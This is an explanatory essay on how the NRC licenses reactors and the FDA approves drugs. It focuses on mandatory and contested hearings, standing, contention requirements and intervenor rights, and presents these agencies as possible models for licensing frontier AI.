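# Licensing Hearings and Intervenor Rights in Nuclear and Drug Regulation as Models for Licensing Frontier AI

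## Licences, hearings and the two agencies used as models

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are US federal agencies that decide whether companies may use certain dangerous technologies. The NRC licenses nuclear reactors and the FDA approves medicines. For both, the law sets what an applicant must prove, who may dispute the evidence and who may challenge the decision in court. Some of those disputes go to a hearing, and some hearings admit an intervenor, a person, group or government that joins someone else's licensing case as a party.

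People who want the government to license frontier models (today's most capable general-purpose AI models) often point to these two agencies. Both judge a product before anyone may use it, largely on evidence from its maker, and a mistake by either can hurt people who had no say in the decision. But the agencies differ greatly in whom they allow to argue about that decision.

### Permission before use

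A licence is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, the general US statute on how federal agencies make decisions, defines the term to include permits, certificates, approvals, registrations and charters. So a reactor's construction permit and an FDA approval are both licences in the legal sense, though an FDA approval is not usually called one.

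Most products can be sold without a licence. If a ladder's rung snaps, the customer who falls can sue, and the prospect of paying damages gives the company a reason to make good ladders. That incentive works less well when the harm could be larger than the company's assets, or when nobody could trace an injury back to its cause. Under licensing, nobody may run the reactor or sell the drug until the agency agrees, and the applicant has to make the case for it. The drawbacks are delay and the loss of any useful products the agency wrongly keeps out.

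A less obvious difference is who represents the people affected. After an accident, the injured are easy to find, and they bring the lawsuit. Before a licence is granted, nobody has been harmed, so the law has to decide in advance whether to let the people at risk argue for themselves or have the agency's staff speak for them.

### Rules, cases, parties and commenters

An agency engages in rulemaking when it writes a general standard for the future, and in adjudication when it decides a particular case and issues an order. The Administrative Procedure Act treats licensing as adjudication. The NRC has recently done both. In March 2026 it began a rulemaking by proposing new procedures for all disputed licensing cases, in *Streamlining Contested Adjudications in Licensing Proceedings* (2026), and invited public comments by 2 April. Its decision to grant a construction permit for one power reactor,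 Kemmerer Unit 1, was an adjudication.

A commenter sends in views that the agency should consider, but cannot make the company answer them or insist on a ruling. A party to the case can submit evidence, respond to the other side's evidence and get a decision on the points it has properly raised.

An adjudicatory hearing is a proceeding in which an agency decides a particular dispute on a record of evidence. Some of these hearings look like trials, with witnesses under oath and lawyers cross-examining them. In others, the decision-makers read written arguments and statements, and nobody needs to speak. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, once believed that the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required formal hearings in every case. According to the NRC, the prevailing view now is that informal hearings satisfy the Act for everything except uranium enrichment plants.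 NRC's *Changes to Adjudicatory Process* (2004) traces the first steps away from trial-type hearings on technical disputes to 1983. Judges now handle contested reactor cases mainly in writing, with oral sessions where they think they need them.

### The path of a reactor application

A company can apply for a construction permit and later an operating licence, or for a combined licence to build and run the plant. NRC staff first check that the application is complete enough to review. If it is, they docket it (formally accept it for review) and publish a notice. Two different hearings are then possible.

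The mandatory hearing takes place even if nobody objects. NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) explains that Congress added it in 1957 because the Atomic Energy Commission was both promoting and regulating nuclear power, and legislators worried that its licensing was opaque. The Act does not define "hearing", so the agency has been able to reshape this one several times. For decades, the hearing was held after the staff had finished their review, to check that the review was good enough. The public could read the documents but could not take part.

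Since June 2026 the mandatory hearing has been a public meeting, which NRC staff run near the proposed site about 30 days after docketing. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) reports that the meeting allows up to three hours of public comment, with five minutes for each speaker, and that written comments are accepted for two more weeks. *NRC guts mandatory sufficiency hearings for Reactor Licensing Effective June 8, 2026*, from the campaign group TMIA, objects that the meeting comes before any safety review exists and produces no findings. The NRC replies that its staff already have the main responsibility for the technical facts, and that a second formal check on their work is unnecessary. Both descriptions are accurate. The new format gives the public a chance to speak, though not as parties, but removes the independent look at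 the finished review. Bills in both houses of Congress would abolish the mandatory hearing.

A contested hearing takes place only if someone requests it and is admitted as a party. Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, requires the NRC to grant a hearing to "any person whose interest may be affected" and to admit that person as a party. The request must include at least one contention, a specific and supported objection to the application. If the NRC admits a contention, a licensing board of legal and technical judges hears the dispute.

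Until now, evidentiary hearings have generally waited for the staff to finish their review. Under a rule the NRC finalized in autumn 2026, hearings start as soon as practicable after a contention is admitted, with the aim of finishing most cases in about a year, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The rule takes effect 30 days after publication and covers only hearing opportunities that open from then on.

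Meanwhile the staff carry out safety and environmental reviews. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent group of experts, advises on the hazards. The NRC is now focusing the committee on first-of-a-kind designs and other questions important to safety (Newsroom America, *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing*, 2026). Under Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, the agency should decide on a new reactor within 18 months.

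Affected people have another chance to request a hearing before the plant runs. If the company holds only a construction permit, they can request one on the operating licence; if no one does, the NRC can issue the licence without a hearing after 30 days' notice. If the company holds a combined licence, the NRC publishes a notice at least 180 days before the planned fuel loading. Affected people then have 60 days to request a hearing, which is limited to whether the plant meets the acceptance criteria in its licence. Their request must show that the plant does not or will not meet the criteria, and what the consequences for safety would be. After granting a hearing, the NRC must still let the plant operate in the meantime if it finds reasonable assurance that the public will be adequately protected.

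### The path of a drug application

A drug company runs clinical trials and sends the results to the FDA, which may approve the drug only if the company offers "substantial evidence". The statute defines this as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts. The next steps depend almost entirely on whether the FDA approves or refuses the drug.

If the FDA approves a drug, the company may start selling it, and no one can demand an adjudicatory hearing before the approval. The FDA may have consulted an advisory committee of outside experts in public, but the committee's vote does not bind the agency.

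*Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States Food and Drug Administration* (Garcia, 2025), an opinion for the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, describes what happens when the FDA decides not to approve a drug application. The FDA first sends the company a complete response letter, which explains why it cannot approve the application in its present form. The company can withdraw the application, fix the problems and resubmit it, or ask for the opportunity for a hearing. If the company asks for that opportunity, the FDA must either approve the drug or issue a notice of opportunity for hearing.

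Despite its name, that notice gives the company only a chance to argue that there should be a hearing. The company submits its evidence, and the FDA holds a hearing only if it sees a genuine and substantial issue of fact. Otherwise the agency refuses the application by administrative summary judgment, a ruling that there is nothing for a hearing to resolve.

Vanda, the company in that case, already sold tasimelteon for a rare sleep disorder and wanted to market it for jet lag. It applied in 2018 and received its complete response letter in 2019. After several meetings and two unsuccessful internal appeals, it asked for the opportunity for a hearing in June 2022, and the FDA issued the notice two months later. In February 2024 the FDA refused both the hearing and the approval. The statute nominally gives the agency 180 days to approve an application or offer the opportunity for a hearing.

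### Going to court

Courts generally review only final agency action, meaning a decision that completes the agency's process. After the complete response letter, Vanda still had several options within the FDA. After the February 2024 order it had none, so it could ask the appeals court to review that order. According to a Justice Department brief, challenges to the NRC's final licensing orders go straight to the federal courts of appeals. The Hobbs Act, which sends them there, allows only a "party aggrieved" to seek review, so outsiders have a second reason to care whether the agency admitted them as parties.

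A challenger who reaches court usually faces arbitrary-and-capricious review. The judges ask whether the agency's decision was reasonable and reasonably explained, not whether they would have decided the same way, and they defer heavily to the agency's reading of the science. Vanda won only in part under this test. The court accepted the FDA's view that a jet lag drug must help people function the next day as well as sleep, because the agency had explained how it drew that requirement from the standard diagnostic manual. But the court set aside the FDA's refusal to hold a hearing, because the agency had dismissed detailed expert testimony as mere assumption. Vanda still did not get its approval, and the case went back to the FDA for further proceedings.

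### The neighbour and the patient

Outsiders can use a contested hearing at the NRC to try to stop the agency from wrongly granting a licence. A hearing at the FDA mainly lets a company challenge a wrongful refusal, or the wrongful withdrawal of an approval it already holds. When the FDA is about to approve a drug, the applicant has no reason to want a hearing and nobody else has a right to one.

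Suppose a woman lives five miles from the site of a proposed reactor and believes the company has assumed too low a flood level. She can speak for five minutes at the public meeting. She can also request a contested hearing, offering the flood level as her contention and some evidence to support it. If the NRC admits her, she becomes an intervenor. The company then has to respond to her evidence, and the licensing board has to rule on the issue unless it is settled or withdrawn first.

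Suppose a man takes an approved sleeping pill whose maker has applied to sell it for a second condition. He thinks the pill causes memory lapses that the trials missed. He can write to the FDA, file a citizen petition (a formal request that the agency take or refrain from some action), or speak at an advisory committee meeting if the agency calls one. The staff may take him seriously, but he cannot demand a hearing at which the company must answer him before the approval. If the FDA refuses the application, any hearing would be at the request of the company, which wants the approval. He might sue after an approval, but a court that took the case would normally review the FDA's existing record rather than hold a new hearing.

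This difference is partly defensible, because a patient can stop taking a pill more easily than a neighbour can move away from a reactor. But the patient has no practical way to check the trials and depends on the FDA having read them properly.

Neighbours are also in a weaker position than the wording of section 189a suggests. In November 1972 a group called BPI petitioned to join a reactor case, saying that some of its members lived in the area that a major accident would seriously contaminate (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). The Atomic Energy Commission rejected the petition. BPI argued that the agency could not lawfully require petitioners to show more than an interest that the case might affect. The appeals court disagreed in July 1974, holding that the Act's wording had to give way somewhat to the Commission's power to make its own rules, according to the summary in Environmental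 Law Reporter's *BPI v. Atomic Energy Comm'n* (1974).

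## How a reactor application is heard by a licensing board

Section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act, in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, provides for both contested and mandatory reactor hearings. People can request a contested hearing on a new plant, or when the NRC considers suspending, revoking or amending a licence or transferring it to a new owner. A separate sentence in the section requires a mandatory hearing on every construction permit, after 30 days' notice.

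The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 does not define "hearing". The government has at different times taken the word to mean a trial with sworn witnesses, an exchange of papers and, most recently, a public meeting.

### Who sits on a board

Contested cases normally go to a licensing board of three judges. *Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires one judge to be qualified to run a proceeding and the other two to have technical or other expertise suited to the dispute. A lawyer, a hydrologist and a nuclear engineer might hear a case about flooding. Congress authorized these boards in 1962. At most agencies, by contrast, a single administrative law judge conducts formal hearings unless the agency's leaders preside.

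According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Panel, Chief Counsel, and Support Staff*, the judges are agency employees whom the Commission appoints and whose decisions it can review. The Administrative Procedure Act and long-standing agency policy protect their independence while they decide a case.

### A contested case from notice to appeal

For a neighbour who thinks a reactor company has assumed too low a flood level, the case begins with a notice in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. Under the NRC's June 2026 policy, a single notice may announce that the agency has docketed the application, give the date of the mandatory hearing, and explain how to request a contested one.

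The NRC's 2004 rule gave people who wanted to intervene 60 days to file a petition. They had to show standing (a sufficient stake in the case) and state their contentions in the same petition. One commenter had proposed splitting it in two, so that people would learn whether they had standing before they had to submit contentions. The NRC refused, but it lengthened the deadline from the 45 days it had first proposed.

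The board then decides whether to admit the neighbour and which of her contentions to hear. If it admits the flood contention, she and the company must each disclose, without waiting for a request, the names of expert witnesses, the experts' reports, relevant documents and data, and a list of anything they are withholding as privileged. The NRC staff keep a hearing file with the application, the agency's safety and environmental reports on it, and the agency's correspondence with the company. She usually cannot question the company's engineers under oath before the hearing, as she could before trial in an ordinary lawsuit.

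The parties then submit written arguments and testimony. The company's hydrologist explains the flood estimate, the neighbour's hydrologist (if she has one) explains what is wrong with it, and each replies to the other. A party can ask the board to dismiss a contention before the evidentiary hearing. If the board does not dismiss it, the judges question the experts at the hearing. The parties can suggest questions in advance, but the judges do not have to ask them.

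The neighbour must offer enough support to get her contention admitted. After that, the company bears the burden of proof, as the Administrative Procedure Act requires of applicants in licensing hearings. If the evidence on the flood level is evenly balanced, the company should lose the point.

The NRC staff may also take part as a party. Once they have reviewed the design and found it acceptable, their evidence usually helps the company. But the NRC believes that a licensing hearing should test the company's proposal, and that extensive early demands for staff documents take reviewers away from their review. The board is not meant to redo the staff's work either. If the judges notice a safety problem that no party has raised, they refer it to the Commission, which may add it to the case or leave it to the staff.

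The board rules in an initial decision, which the losing party can appeal to the Commission, the NRC's five-member governing body. By default the decision takes effect at once, so the NRC can issue the licence while an appeal is pending. Under the 2004 rule, a party could appeal in the middle of a case only if a ruling threatened it with immediate and serious irreparable harm, or affected the basic structure of the proceeding in a pervasive or unusual way.

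Real cases are messier than this. Companies amend their applications, and the NRC reports that parties frequently file new or revised contentions in response.

### How the NRC moved away from trials

A neighbour who objected to a reactor in the 1960s would have faced a hearing much more like a trial. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had chosen that format deliberately. Cyr (1999), the NRC's general counsel, recounts in *Re-Examination of the NRC Hearing Process* that the AEC expected sworn testimony and cross-examination to resolve safety questions more completely and to build public confidence in the plants. Trial-type hearings also helped the AEC answer the suspicion that it would go easy on reactors because it promoted nuclear power. Its official position was that the Atomic Energy Act required such hearings.

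Influential members of Congress disagreed. In 1962 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy rejected a proposal to explicitly authorize informal hearings because it thought the agency could already hold them. A Senate subcommittee wrote the same year that an administrative "lawsuit" might be a poor way to decide whether to license a reactor. The agency kept holding trial-like hearings anyway, and some lasted as long as seven years, according to Selya (2004), in *Citizens Awareness Network, Inc. v. United States of America*.

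The NRC moved away from full trial procedure slowly, partly because its predecessor had insisted for so long that it had to use it. In 1982 the NRC decided a dispute over a nuclear materials licence in West Chicago on written submissions alone, and a federal appeals court upheld that approach the next year. Reactor cases still got the full trial procedure.

In a 1999 paper, Cyr laid out the legal case for replacing formal hearings with informal ones. The Administrative Procedure Act's formal procedures apply when a statute calls for a decision "on the record" after a hearing. Section 189a mentions only "a hearing", and courts usually presume that an informal hearing is enough when a statute doesn't say "on the record". Cyr found this argument convincing, but she warned the commissioners not to count on winning in court, because the agency's early interpretation and long practice supported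 formal hearings.

In January 2004 the NRC adopted a rule that made the informal procedure the default for reactor cases, with automatic disclosure of documents and judges asking the questions. The board can still use trial procedures for a contention that depends on motive or intent, or on the credibility of an eyewitness to a past event. It might use them for a claim that an inspector knowingly signed off a cracked pipe, but normally not for a dispute about flood statistics.

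### The argument over cross-examination

Citizens' groups challenged the rule in the First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, with support from the attorneys general of five states. They objected to losing pre-trial discovery (the power to demand documents and answers from the other side) and to the new limits on cross-examination. The new disclosure duties made up for much of the lost discovery, but nothing in the rule similarly offset the limits on cross-examination, and the court found that part of the case harder.

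The groups valued cross-examination mainly because expert witnesses are expensive. A group that cannot afford a hydrologist can still make a case by having its lawyer question the company's hydrologist to expose weak points. The groups also argued that the public would have more confidence in a licence if it had seen the company's witnesses challenged. The NRC's own administrative judges agreed that cross-examination helps to resolve many licensing disputes. They pointed out that witnesses exaggerate less when they know they will have to defend what they say.

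The NRC replied that cross-examination is most useful when someone may be lying or misremembering. Experts in a licensing case often agree on the data and disagree about what to infer from it. The agency argued that the judge who writes the decision can best see where the evidence is weak, and that leaving the questions to that judge keeps the hearing short. One commenter on the rule added that the proper answer to an expert is a written rebuttal from another expert.

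The NRC's case is stronger than that of an agency without technical judges, because two of the board's members can probably follow the hydrology. But judges ask what they need to know to decide, and they may never think of the question the neighbour's lawyer had prepared. Advising people to answer an expert with an expert also doesn't help those who cannot pay for one.

In December 2004 the court upheld the rule, but it did not decide whether section 189a requires formal hearings. Selya, who wrote the main opinion, concluded that the question made no difference because the new procedures met the Administrative Procedure Act's standard for formal hearings. That Act does not mention discovery, and it guarantees only the cross-examination needed "for a full and true disclosure of the facts". The NRC assured the court that its own test for allowing cross-examination meant the same thing.

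The court upheld the rule with reservations. Selya called the explanation for dropping discovery "thin" because the agency had not analysed its experience with past cases. That might have been enough to strike down a rule about safety standards, but courts give agencies more latitude over their own procedures. He added that the court might well have rejected a complete ban on cross-examination. It accepted this rule because boards can still allow cross-examination when they think it is needed to develop the record, and Selya left open a new challenge if boards refused it where it was necessary. Public Citizen, one of the groups that sued, says the case also forced the NRC to make concessions about the rule's scope.

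A second judge, Lipez, agreed with the result but was exasperated, writing that "countless hours were wasted." The NRC and its opponents had spent years arguing over whether the agency was exempt from the formal-hearing requirements, even though those requirements had never demanded anything like a civil trial. The agency mentioned this reading only in passing, mostly in a few sentences of the final rule, and the groups' opening briefs did not address it.

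### Two licences or one

The older system requires a construction permit first and an operating licence later, which gives objectors two chances of a hearing. The second is valuable to them because they can examine the built plant, but it is a serious financial risk for the company, which may have spent years building something it cannot yet run.

In 1989 the NRC created an alternative in Part 52 of its regulations. The agency could approve a standard reactor design once, by rule, so companies would not have to defend the same design at every site. A company could then apply for a combined licence to build and operate a plant, with the main hearing held before construction.

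Once a plant was finished, the 1989 rule let neighbours dispute only whether it met the acceptance criteria, a limit that is still law. The rule also let the Commission decide whether to hold a hearing. Neighbours who thought the criteria were too weak could only ask the agency to change them.

The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, a campaign group, sued over Part 52. Three judges of the appeals court in Washington struck down the provisions on hearings after construction, but in 1992 the full court upheld all of Part 52. Congress then endorsed the approach in legislation. Section 189a now lets the Commission choose a formal or informal procedure for hearings after construction. It also requires the Commission to decide, as far as possible, within 180 days of the notice or by the planned date for loading fuel, whichever is later.

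Under a combined licence, most of the argument takes place before construction, when changing the design is still cheap. This is sensible, but it makes objecting harder for neighbours, who have to find flaws in a plant that has not been built.

### The mandatory hearing after May 2026

Mandatory hearings had been shrinking long before 2026. Morgan Lewis, a law firm that advises nuclear companies, describes early hearings in which licensing boards examined a wide range of issues in detail, sometimes for years, often because the company kept revising its application. Few hearings took place in the three decades after the 1970s. In 2010 the commissioners decided to conduct the hearings for combined licences themselves, and in 2024 the agency moved to a process based entirely on written submissions from the company and the staff. Someone other than the reviewers still had to consider whether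 the finished review was good enough.

The agency removed that step in two stages. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), a final rule that took effect on 15 May 2026, deleted two regulations that required the presiding officer in a mandatory hearing to make specific environmental findings. For example, the presiding officer had to decide whether the staff's environmental review was adequate, and had to weigh costs, benefits and reasonable alternatives to decide whether the permit should be issued.

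Those duties dated from *Calvert Cliffs' Coordinating Committee v. Atomic Energy Commission*, a 1971 decision of the appeals court in Washington. The new National Environmental Policy Act required federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of their decisions, but the Atomic Energy Commission's mandatory hearings covered safety and could leave out environmental issues. The court ruled this unlawful, and in 1972 the agency wrote the environmental findings into its regulations.

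The NRC now reads *Calvert Cliffs* as requiring hearings to treat safety and the environment equally. Under this reading, a hearing that must produce safety findings must also produce environmental findings, but a hearing that produces neither is lawful. In 2007, the agency removed the requirement for safety findings but kept the one for environmental findings. The 2026 rule removed that requirement too, and stated that the NRC's rules for adjudications do not apply to mandatory reactor hearings.

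This argument is logically consistent, though it turns a decision that made the agency examine more into permission to examine less. Morgan Lewis describes *Calvert Cliffs* somewhat more broadly, as a ruling against treating environmental review as peripheral to licensing. An opponent could use that reading to argue that the review must still be a real part of the decision, even if it isn't part of a hearing. The NRC would presumably answer that its staff still do the full review.

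The June policy then turned the mandatory hearing into the early public meeting. The commissioners delegated responsibility for it to the agency's executive director, and a staff facilitator runs it with at least one senior official present. The company may present for up to 30 minutes. The staff answer questions at the meeting where they can, publish a summary afterwards, and consider the public's comments in their review "as appropriate". The policy also covers applications already under review, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Modernizes Reactor Licensing Hearings, Moves Public Input Earlier in Process* (2026). The agency did not seek public comment on either change.

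The change helps people without lawyers. The neighbour can now tell the reviewers about a flood that her family remembers but that is missing from the company's records, while they can still look into it. The NRC notes that a 1957 congressional study called for a similar way for people to give their views early without the burden of a contested case. The staff also save the time they used to spend preparing for a hearing at the end, and that hearing can no longer delay the licence. The agency said it lacked reliable data to estimate how much time this would save.

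The loss is harder to measure. Staff who know someone else will examine their conclusions have a reason to write them up carefully, even if the examiner rarely objects. The policy statement does not report how often the old hearing exposed a mistake. A low count could mean that the NRC gave up little, or that the prospect of a hearing kept the reviews good.

The NRC's main argument is that the reason for the hearing disappeared in 1974, when Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave the promotion of nuclear power to a different agency. TMIA calls this "fiction" and says the NRC promotes nuclear power every day. That overstates the case, since promotion is legally the Department of Energy's job. But Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to consider the economic and national-security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing work, alongside safety, so the conflict between promotion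 and regulation that worried Congress in 1957 still exists in a weaker form.

If Congress abolishes the mandatory hearing, the early meeting will become optional for the NRC. The House bill to abolish the hearing has one Republican and two Democratic sponsors, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NRC could hold mandatory hearings sooner* (2026).

Contested hearings remain, but a board considers only the contentions it has admitted. If the neighbour disputes the flood level and nobody mentions the backup generators, the judges will normally not examine the generators. In defending the June policy, the NRC pointed out that its staff consult the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards when an application raises significant new issues. New designs should still get expert scrutiny from outside the staff, even with the committee's narrower role, which its chairman supported, according to Newsroom America.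 A familiar design at a site where nobody files an admissible contention may get very little outside scrutiny, and no judge will have to read the finished review before the NRC issues the permit.

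## How outsiders become parties to a reactor case

An outsider who wants to join a reactor case must show standing and offer at least one contention that the licensing board agrees to hear. Standing is usually easy to show for someone who lives near the site. Most of the work and nearly all of the money go into the contention.

### Standing

The NRC borrows its test for standing from the federal courts. The petitioner must describe a concrete injury that the licence could cause her and a ruling in her favour could prevent. Disliking nuclear power isn't enough, and fear of higher electricity bills doesn't count either, because the Atomic Energy Act protects people from radiation, not high prices.

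Taken literally, the test for standing would exclude almost everyone, since nobody can prove in advance that a reactor will have an accident. Licensing boards therefore presume that people who live near a power reactor have standing, without asking each of them to explain how radiation would reach their home. The presumption extends well beyond immediate neighbours because an accident could spread radioactive material a long way. Someone who lives five miles from the site and worries about flooding can meet the test by giving her address. In cases about smaller sources of radiation, petitioners usually have to explain the danger themselves.

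A campaign group can gain standing through its members by naming at least one who would have standing on her own and showing that she has agreed to let the group represent her.

People without standing have had one other way to become parties, "discretionary intervention", under which a board could admit someone who might be useful to the case. According to a history written by the NRC, the agency went beyond the minimum the Act requires by allowing this. Such requests have hardly ever succeeded. In its March 2026 proposal on contested hearings, the NRC (2026) found only two cases since 2004 in which a board had allowed discretionary intervention. In the first, the petitioner was the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, which turned out to have standing anyway. In the second, an enforcement case about Andrew Siemaszko, the Commission overturned the board in 2006 and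 noted that the agency had not granted such a request in the previous dozen years.

The NRC proposed to abolish discretionary intervention because handling requests that fail wastes time. Abolishing it would change little in practice, but it would confirm that a reactor engineer who has spotted a real flaw but lives 1,000 miles away can take part only as a witness for somebody who lives closer.

### What a contention must contain

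eCFR's *Subpart C—Rules of General Applicability*, the government's online text of the NRC's hearing rules, sets out six requirements in section 2.309(f)(1). For each contention, the petitioner must:

1. state the specific issue of law or fact that she wants the board to decide;
2. briefly explain the basis for raising it;
3. show that it falls within the scope of the case;
4. show that it is material to a finding the NRC must make before it can act on the application;
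5. give the facts or expert opinions that support her, and cite the documents she intends to rely on;
6. show a genuine dispute with the company, either by citing the parts of the application she disputes and saying why, or by identifying required information that the application leaves out.

According to the NRC history, the agency re-examined its standards as hearings grew longer and added the requirements for supporting facts and a genuine dispute "to prevent intervention abuses".

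Suppose the neighbour writes that the river floods every few years, that the climate is getting worse, and that she doesn't believe the company has taken the danger seriously. She may well be right, but the judges would refuse to hear her objection because they cannot tell which flood estimate she disputes, what is wrong with it, or whether anyone who understands rivers agrees with her.

Now suppose she finds the estimate on page 118 of the company's safety report, which puts the highest likely flood at 31 feet, based on river readings that begin in 1950. She hires a hydrologist, who signs a statement that old high-water marks show a flood of 36 feet in 1913 and explains how he dated them. The company plans to put its emergency pumps at 33 feet. NRC rules require a reactor's designers to allow for the most severe natural events reported in the area's history, so she argues that the agency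 can't accept the design until the company redoes its estimate.

The worry is the same, but this version should pass. The board has a specific factual question to decide, whether the design must allow for a 36-foot flood. The hydrologist's statement supplies the basis and the support. Site safety is within the scope of a construction-permit case, and the legal requirement on natural hazards makes the issue material. Her citation of page 118 shows exactly where she and the company disagree.

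She does not have to prove at this stage that the 1913 flood happened. The NRC, quoting its own 1989 rule on contentions, describes the aim as finding issues that deserve an "inquiry in depth", which comes later. But when the board decides whether to admit her contention, it can consider whether her expert is qualified, as the Commission confirmed in a 2010 decision on the planned Levy County reactors in Florida.

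She also has to support her contention in her first filing. The company will answer that the contention is inadmissible, and she may reply, but under a 2006 Commission decision she may not add new supporting documents in her reply. If she files the vague version and hires the hydrologist only after reading the company's answer, she is probably too late. The Commission wrote in 2004 that its requirements demand "a level of discipline and preparedness" from petitioners, who must examine the public documents and set out their claims at the start.

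The sixth requirement allows two kinds of contention. Our neighbour argues that the company's flood estimate is inadequate. If the application didn't mention a dam upstream, she could instead argue that the company left out a required analysis. An omission is much easier to show, and she might not need a hydrologist. But the company can cure the omission by supplying the analysis. If she thinks the new analysis is bad, she has to file a new contention against it, this time with an expert. The NRC complained in March that petitioners often don't make clear which kind they are offering, so the company, the staff and the judges have to prepare for both.

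### Issues that are already closed

Some well-supported contentions fail because the NRC has already settled the issue in an earlier proceeding. Petitioners can reopen a certified standard design only if the NRC waives its own rule. An early site permit, which approves a location before the company has chosen a reactor, also settles questions about the site. The neighbour could find that the NRC settled the flood level years ago, in a case she never heard about.

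The agency does the same with some environmental questions. In July 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the agency's use of a generic analysis of severe accidents when it renews plant licences, according to *Federal Court Upholds NRC’s Generic Severe-Accident Review for Nuclear Plant License Renewals* (Patel, 2026). A decent argument for deciding common questions once is that otherwise the same experts would give the same evidence at dozens of plants, at great expense, and different boards might reach different answers. The argument is weaker when a plant is unusual in a way that the generic analysis missed.

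In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1984), the appeals court in Washington held that the NRC cannot exclude from a hearing an issue that is material to its licensing decision. For example, if the agency has to decide whether a plant can survive a flood before it grants the permit, it can't leave that question to its staff and refuse to hear from anyone else. Otherwise the agency could grant a hearing on everything except the questions that decided the case, and the right to a hearing under Section 189a would mean very little.

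This protects petitioners only while an issue remains part of the decision. If the law stops requiring the NRC to consider something, the issue is no longer material and a contention about it fails. This could happen to environmental contentions, because the NRC is separately revising its environmental review rules and has acknowledged that the changes could affect which issues people may raise in contested hearings.

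### What admission brings

Once the board admits the neighbour's flood contention, she gets the company's documents, can file testimony, and can appeal to the Commission if she loses. Someone whose petition is denied can appeal the denial within the agency but may be unable to challenge the licence itself in court, as happened to a company called Fasken in *NRC v. Texas*.

Intervenors will get somewhat less help with documents than they used to. The NRC finalized a rule in autumn 2026 that ends the staff's duty to compile a hearing file in cases announced from 3 December, according to *The NRC Put a Clock on Reactor Hearings*, an investment newsletter (Gayed, 2026). The rule also generally excludes internal text and voice messages from the documents that parties must disclose. The NRC had argued that most of the hearing file is already in its public document database. That's a reasonable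 answer for a law firm that searches the database every week, but a first-time intervenor may miss having the staff collect the relevant papers.

Admission also gives her some bargaining power. The company would rather not defend its flood estimate in front of three judges, and might agree to raise the pumps by four feet if she withdraws. The parties or the board resolve many admitted contentions before any evidentiary hearing.

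### States, local governments and tribes

Under section 2.309, a state, local government or federally recognized tribe, unlike other petitioners, does not need to show standing if the reactor would be inside its boundaries. It still needs an admissible contention to become a full party in its own right.

If the board has admitted someone else's contention, a government with an interest in the case can join the hearing on it without submitting a contention of its own. It can present evidence, question witnesses where the board lets the parties do so, and seek review of the decision, and it does not have to say whether it supports or opposes the licence. This suits a county that does not oppose nuclear power but would have to organize an evacuation and knows that a bridge on the planned route closes in heavy rain.

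The county may not need a lawyer either. The NRC has allowed state and local bodies to send an authorized official instead, and has let a member or officer represent a private group. In March 2026 it proposed to end both practices, so that only individuals could appear without a lawyer. It said that non-lawyers had often misunderstood the procedure, made arguments a board could not consider, and filed papers the rules do not permit, and that these problems took time to sort out.

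The agency expected groups to respond by spending their existing resources on lawyers, which seems doubtful for a group that has only its members' free time. Gayed reports that the final rule kept the ability of non-lawyers "to represent themselves". The proposal had never threatened that ability for individuals, so this presumably means that a non-lawyer member can still represent a group.

### Documents the public cannot see

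Some of the information a petitioner needs is secret. Companies ask the NRC to withhold commercially valuable information, such as the details of a new fuel. The agency also withholds "safeguards information", which covers details of a plant's physical protection, such as its guards and barriers, that would help an attacker.

A petitioner may need sensitive documents to write her contention, before any board has admitted her as a party. Under rules the NRC adopted in 2008, she can request access and, if refused, seek review of that ruling without waiting for the rest of the case. She must explain why she needs the material, and for safeguards information she must also pass a background check. If she gets access, a protective order or non-disclosure agreement limits whom she may show the documents to and how she may use them. The board can then close part of the hearing to the public.

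So secrecy does not have to defeat a contention, but it means the petitioner must file another application when already short of time. Boards have sometimes made allowances. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, when security information became unavailable, a board in a case about the McGuire and Catawba plants gave people longer to request a hearing.

The NRC's stated policy on what companies may withhold is to balance the protection of their competitive positions against the public's right to information. In November 2025 it removed a provision from its rule on withholding confidential information without inviting comment. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Issues Final Rule Revising Certain Rules of Practice* (2025) observed that the change appeared to affect the public interest to some degree.

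### How often petitions succeed

The tests are strict, but outsiders often pass them. Over the past 20 years, the NRC granted hearing requests in 60% of the proceedings in which someone filed one. For the next five years, it expects requests in about 15 proceedings a year, and expects to grant a request in nine of them and hold an evidentiary hearing in five.

| Type of application | How often people have contested it |
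|---|---|
| Combined licences and early site permits for large reactors | Nearly always |
| Reactor licence renewals | Often |
| Reactor licence amendments | Rarely |

The 60% figure is a share of proceedings, so a case counts as a success even if five groups filed 40 contentions and the board admitted only one. The share of individual contentions that boards admit could be far lower. The figure also leaves out everyone who looked at the six requirements and gave up. Intervenors who get a hearing can still fail to stop the licence. The NRC has granted eight combined licences for large reactors, four of them after an evidentiary hearing. An intervenor might still have won a change such as a better flood wall, which a count of licences wouldn't show.

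I would put more weight on the contrast between types of application.

People nearly always contest the licence for a large new reactor, where the stakes are obvious and campaign groups are already watching. They rarely contest amendments to existing licences, even though some amendments let a plant run at higher power.

### Who pays

The NRC has no data on what petitioners spend. Its rough guess is 1,950 hours of work per proceeding, about half of what it assumes for the company. If lawyers did half of that work at $734 an hour, the average rate in the NRC's estimate for companies' lawyers, their fees alone would be about $700,000. Many groups pay much less because they find a lawyer who charges little and a retired engineer who volunteers. Groups that can't find such help have to raise the money or stay out of the proceeding.

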